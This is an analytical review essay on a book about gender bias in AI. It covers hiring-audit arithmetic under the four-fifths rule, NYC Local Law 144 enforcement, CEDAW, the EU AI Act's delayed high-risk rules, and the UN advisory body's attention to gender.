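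Fournier-Tombs tells the story from the passenger's perspective, but many of the women at risk are drivers. Indonesia had more than 4 million app-based motorcycle taxi drivers by the end of 2024, and about a fifth of them, or around 800,000, were women, according to Konde.co's *The Path of Ojol Women* (2025). A second article in the series, *Women Ojol's Path, Betting on Asphalt and Algorithms* (2025), describes them as caught between insecure work and unpaid duties at home. Their situation fits the book's theme of care and safety better than the passengers' story does, and checking a driver's face does not protect her from her customer.

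### Would women build safer tools?

Fournier-Tombs argues that women often have different life experiences from men and so would think of different products and features. She suggests chatbots for victims of domestic violence, tools for women's health and applications that help with care work. She also wants women in AI so that they get a fair share of its money and influence, a reason that holds even if they would build the same things as men.

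Grab offers some support for her view. The Jakarta Post reported that Grab's female co-founder, Tan Hooi Ling, was a driving force behind the company's heavy spending on safety, and Grab had its safety features before Gojek did. But Grab also set up private meetings between victims and the men they accused, despite having a woman near the top.

Vargas-Solar writes that diverse teams create more robust AI models, but she doesn't test the claim. Cowgill and colleagues (2020) tested part of it in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* They asked about 400 AI engineers to each write a program that predicted people's math scores, and randomly assigned them either biased or better training data. Most of the bias in the predictions came from the data. The women's programs were no less biased than the men's. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging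 predictions across groups improved accuracy.

This result weakens the idea that hiring women will remove bias by itself. Prejudiced hiring records will still produce a prejudiced program, whoever writes the code, unless somebody checks the results and has the authority to change them. A woman may be more likely to think of that check, but a company can also require it. The experiment did not test Fournier-Tombs's other point, because the researchers set the engineers' task. In a real company, people also decide which product to build, and a team's experience could matter more in that decision than in writing the code.

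A woman who designs a good tool for carers still has to find an investor who expects to make money from it, and her customers may earn nothing for their work. Seo and Chung argue that much of women's work, especially unpaid care, attracts too little investment for AI to support it at all. They add that automating parts of caring jobs can lower the status and pay of the people who do them.

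## What changes does the author propose, and how were they received?

Fournier-Tombs wants programs to be checked for how they treat women before release, no matter who wrote them. She told the We Are PoWEr Podcast that the most important steps are to raise awareness and to audit and test every hiring and lending tool before it is deployed. She wants companies that make text and image generators to keep testing them for stereotypes and to hold back any that would harm gender equality. She also wants women "front and center" in developing AI.

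Fournier-Tombs argues that one job or mortgage can change the course of a life, so a tool that keeps women from getting them does lasting damage. But she doesn't want people to fear AI. She compares it to aviation, which nobody could use if planes kept crashing. She would like AI to help predict disasters, cut carbon emissions and work out which communities must move as the climate changes.

The comparison with aviation is imperfect because everyone notices a plane crash, while a woman rejected by a program gets the same email as every other rejected applicant. Such harm stays hidden unless someone looks for it, which strengthens the case for testing but also makes testing easy to skip. Aviation also has regulators who can ground a plane. In the interview, Fournier-Tombs does not say who should have that power over AI, or how much harm is too much.

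### The recommendations in her UNU report

Fournier-Tombs and colleagues gave more detail in their UNU report, a separate work from the book. They held interviews and workshops in Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines in 2022, and found that recent AI projects there did not yet assess their effects on women. In Thailand and Malaysia, people in private companies knew less about these risks than others did. The report has four recommendations for the region's governments:

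- Set up a committee or task force on AI's effects on society, with a clear chair or lead institution, to assess high-risk uses.
- Write a guideline on gender and AI, either inside a country's general ethics guidelines or as an extra module, to help companies and public bodies build safer products.
- Develop technical standards for every stage of a system's life, from procurement to monitoring after release, and share them across the region.
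- Invest in women through professional networks, training, venture capital for companies that women lead, and a say in policymaking.

The committee would start from the high-risk uses in the EU's 2021 draft AI law, such as hiring and policing, and add local ones, such as face checks on ride-hailing drivers. Each assessment would identify the people a system affects and the vulnerable groups among them, then look for vulnerable groups beyond them. It would estimate the size of the effects, describe how to reduce the harm and spread the benefits, and finally be submitted for certification. Looking beyond the users makes sense because a tool can help them and still hurt others. Sensors that raise rice yields, for example, could widen the gap between farmers who can afford them and women who rent their land and struggle to get loans.

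In some cases the committee could recommend a solution without AI. This comes closest to Fournier-Tombs's idea of withholding harmful tools, and it gives the decision to someone other than the seller.

Some of the technical advice is weaker. The report suggests training systems on equal numbers of records for men and women. That would help a face-recognition system trained on too few images of women, but not a hiring program trained on prejudiced recruiters' decisions. The report also suggests removing details known to stereotype women, though a program can often use other details as substitutes. Its proposals for a standard test set that represents Southeast Asia's population and a safe channel for reporting discrimination are stronger.

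### A bias audit, worked through

Suppose a program screens 100 men and 100 women for a job, and 40 of the men and 24 of the women pass. The auditor divides the lower pass rate by the higher one:

24% ÷ 40% = 0.6

Auditors in the United States commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, under the four-fifths rule. This program would reach 0.8 if 32 women passed. The auditor doesn't need to see the code or prove that anyone meant to discriminate. The same calculation can also detect a program that favours women.

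The size of the group matters as well as the ratio. If a lottery picked 64 of these 200 applicants, men and women would end up at least 16 passes apart only about 2 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With ten men and ten women, five passes against three also gives a ratio of 0.6, but a lottery would produce a gap of at least two passes about 65 per cent of the time.

Missing answers can hide a problem. If 34 of the 100 women passed instead of 24, the ratio would be a comfortable 0.85. But if another 50 women left the question about their sex blank and only 10 of them passed, the true pass rate for women would be 44 out of 150, and the ratio would drop to 0.73.

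The four-fifths rule can also overlook bias that researchers find by changing only the name on a CV. The largest gap between men and women in Gao and colleagues' test of 13 models was 5.8 percentage points. If 40 per cent of men and 45.8 per cent of women pass, the ratio is 0.87 and the program meets the rule. If only 10 per cent of men pass, the same gap gives a ratio of 0.63 and the program fails. A careful auditor would therefore use both the rule and the name test. Neither suits an image generator, which doesn't pass or reject anyone. An auditor of an image generator must first decide whether women should make up half of the engineers it depicts, the same share as among real engineers, or some other share.

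### Which kind of fairness?

A low ratio doesn't prove that the program is unfair. Suppose the job requires a licence, which 50 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women hold, and the program passes 80 per cent of the licence holders of each sex. It then passes 40 men and 24 women, so the ratio is still 0.6, although a woman with a licence has the same chance as a man with one. The employer would have to pass 32 women to raise the ratio to 0.8 without passing fewer men, but only 30 women have licences. It could instead reach 0.8 by turning away ten more licensed men.

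American law recognises both ideas of fairness. According to the National Law Review, "disparate treatment" means intentionally treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex, while "disparate impact" means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, as the licence probably would be.

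The federal government is retreating from disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the federal guidelines on it were unconstitutional, on the grounds that they pressured employers into racial discrimination to avoid liability for unequal outcomes. The same objection could apply to sex. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, also plans to rescind parts of its Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the official agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared by early December.

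The experts Maurer (2026) consulted for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* still advise employers to keep testing. That seems sensible, since the department's opinion does not bind the courts, and states and cities have their own laws. But Fournier-Tombs's proposal to test every tool now faces a dispute that testing cannot settle, about whether unequal results are a problem in themselves.

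### What New York City's audit law has achieved

New York City has tried something close to the first half of her proposal. Mayuga (2025), the head of the city agency that enforces Local Law 144 of 2021, told the city council that the law bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and requires them to publish information about the audit. The law does not require any particular score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although the published ratio could help a rejected applicant's legal case.

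The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city agency's work and in December 2025 called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the agency had found one.

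The main difficulty is that the law relies on employers to disclose their own use of AI, so it will mostly reach the honest ones. The agency struggled to spot violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits, according to a statement on the findings that the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants often didn't know that a program had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

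These figures cover only missing paperwork, so they don't show whether the law made hiring fairer to women. Measuring that would take pass rates from before and after the law. Illinois has taken a different approach. Since January 2026, its employers have had to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and the state forbids using it in a way that discriminates, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The ban addresses discrimination directly, but an applicant may still have trouble proving it without an audit.

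### How CEDAW could apply

Fournier-Tombs and her UNU colleagues start from CEDAW. The treaty doesn't mention AI, but three of its duties apply well to her examples.

Article 11 requires governments to ensure that women have the same job opportunities as men, including the same selection criteria. A program that takes points off for the word "women's" applies a different criterion. This counts as discrimination even if the developers had good intentions, because the treaty's definition covers effects as well as purposes. Article 13 gives women an equal right to bank loans, mortgages and other credit. A government could act on it by requiring lenders that use phone data to report approvals, loan sizes and repayments by sex. Regulators could then check for the lending gap that Smith's interviewees described.

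Article 5, on stereotypes, directs governments to take "appropriate measures" to change customs that rest on fixed roles for men and women. For instance, a ministry could test an image generator for stereotypes before buying it for schools. But "appropriate measures" is so vague that it would be hard to show when a government had done too little. The article also directs governments to promote the idea that men and women share responsibility for raising children, which is very close to the book's argument about care.

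CEDAW binds governments, not companies. It obliges governments to act against discrimination by businesses, but a woman with a complaint about an app must normally start with her own country's law. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, signed the treaty in 1980 but has never ratified it. CEDAW also prohibits only discrimination against women, so it offers little to a man whom a newer chat model marks down. Article 5 may still apply if the model favours women mainly for jobs that women already dominate, because the article covers stereotyped roles for both sexes.

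### The EU's AI Act and its critics

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further towards what Fournier-Tombs wants. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict rules for "high-risk" ones, which include hiring and credit decisions. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, look for bias in their data, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they sell the product. Makers of hiring software carry out this assessment themselves.

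These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them from 2 August 2026. The EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties will apply to high-risk systems in employment and education from 2 December 2027, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. They will apply to AI inside regulated products from August 2028.

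One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard on quality management. The UNU report also relies on standards, and Europe's experience suggests that it could take years for several countries to agree on them.

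The amendment also made two changes that Fournier-Tombs might welcome. The first widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help auditors compare, say, Black women with white men, because EU privacy law restricts data on ethnicity much more tightly than data on sex. The second banned "nudification", the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It is the clearest example so far of a government keeping a tool off the market because of a harm that falls mostly on women. The high-risk list does not cover ordinary stereotyping, such as an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman.

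Feminist critics think the Act pays too little attention to women. In *Gender Bias in AI Systems*, Ayata (2026) counted two uses of "gender" in the Act's main articles. Only one explicitly concerns gender equality, and it appears in an article on voluntary codes of conduct. The European Parliament had wanted gender equality to be a requirement for high-risk systems. The European Commission explained in its impact assessment that it had left out some of Parliament's proposals as "too vague for a legal act and too difficult to operationalize". Ayata also objects that the Act offers no clear route to justice for a woman rejected by a biased hiring system. Drawing on a report for the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation, she discusses adding a gender impact assessment similar to the one in the UNU report.

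Counting words is weak evidence, because a rule against discrimination protects women whether or not it names them, and EU law already forbids sex discrimination in hiring. The Commission's worry about vagueness was also reasonable, because "gender equality" in the licence example could mean equal pass rates or equal chances for equally qualified people, and a manufacturer would need to know which. Ayata's point about redress is harder to answer. The Act lets people complain to a regulator and, in many cases, ask for an explanation, but neither compensates a woman for a job she lost. She can sue under equality law only if she suspects that a program treated her unfairly and can get evidence.

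Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act already overregulates high-risk systems, and calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly allow more time. How far this criticism applies to Fournier-Tombs's proposal depends on what she means by testing. Calculating a pass ratio takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet. Collecting reliable records, hiring an independent auditor and repeating the work after every update cost far more, and that expense is hardest on small companies. She wants developers to test "always", which is expensive for products that change every few weeks.

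### The book's reception and the UN

The book has attracted little public notice. Three years after publication, no scholarly journal seems to have reviewed it, and there is no sign that citations of it have shaped policy or that any course assigns it. Coverage consists mainly of a library-style listing, promotion by UNU and the podcast interview. Many short academic titles go unreviewed, so this is weak evidence about the book's quality, but it means that specialists have not publicly tested its claims.

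Fournier-Tombs had a more direct route into policy as research lead for the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres launched the body in October 2023, the month the book came out, to recommend how countries should govern AI together. In United Nations University's *Now Is Our Chance to Govern AI for Women’s Empowerment* (2024), the university's head, Tshilidzi Marwala, described the body as gender-balanced and called gender an "essential cross-cutting issue" in its work. Marwala also called for regular audits that tell users about any remaining bias.

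Marwa Azelmat, a digital rights expert at the charity RNW Media, did not think that was enough. Donback (2024) reported in *How can the UN's new advisory body on AI help drive gender* that she wanted one of the body's working groups to deal only with gender. "Gender slips between the lines" in such bodies, Azelmat said. She also thought the selection of members favoured high-level experts over grassroots leaders.

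Azelmat's complaint resembles Ayata's about the AI Act. Treating gender as part of every subject makes sense because bias can turn up in hiring, credit and health, and a separate group on gender is easy for the others to ignore. But it also leaves nobody in particular responsible for gender. The body's interim report did call for more women in the development, use and governance of AI. It is unclear how much of that came from Fournier-Tombs, who as a research lead did not necessarily decide how the body divided its work.

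UN agencies were making similar arguments before her book. In 2020 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, recommended making gender equality a separate principle in AI governance, and the UNU report based its proposed guideline partly on that work. UN Women made the case again in its 2026 article for the Inter Press Service, though there is no evidence that the book prompted the article.

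A coalition that UN Women convened in 2021 also set 2026 as the deadline for a more concrete goal, doubling the share of women working in technology and innovation. Marwala reported that nearly 90 per cent of its members' commitments were on track in 2023, but those commitments were to policies and programmes and did not measure how many women had jobs in the field. Marwala also put women at 30 per cent of the world's technology professionals, so doubling their share would bring it to 60 per cent.
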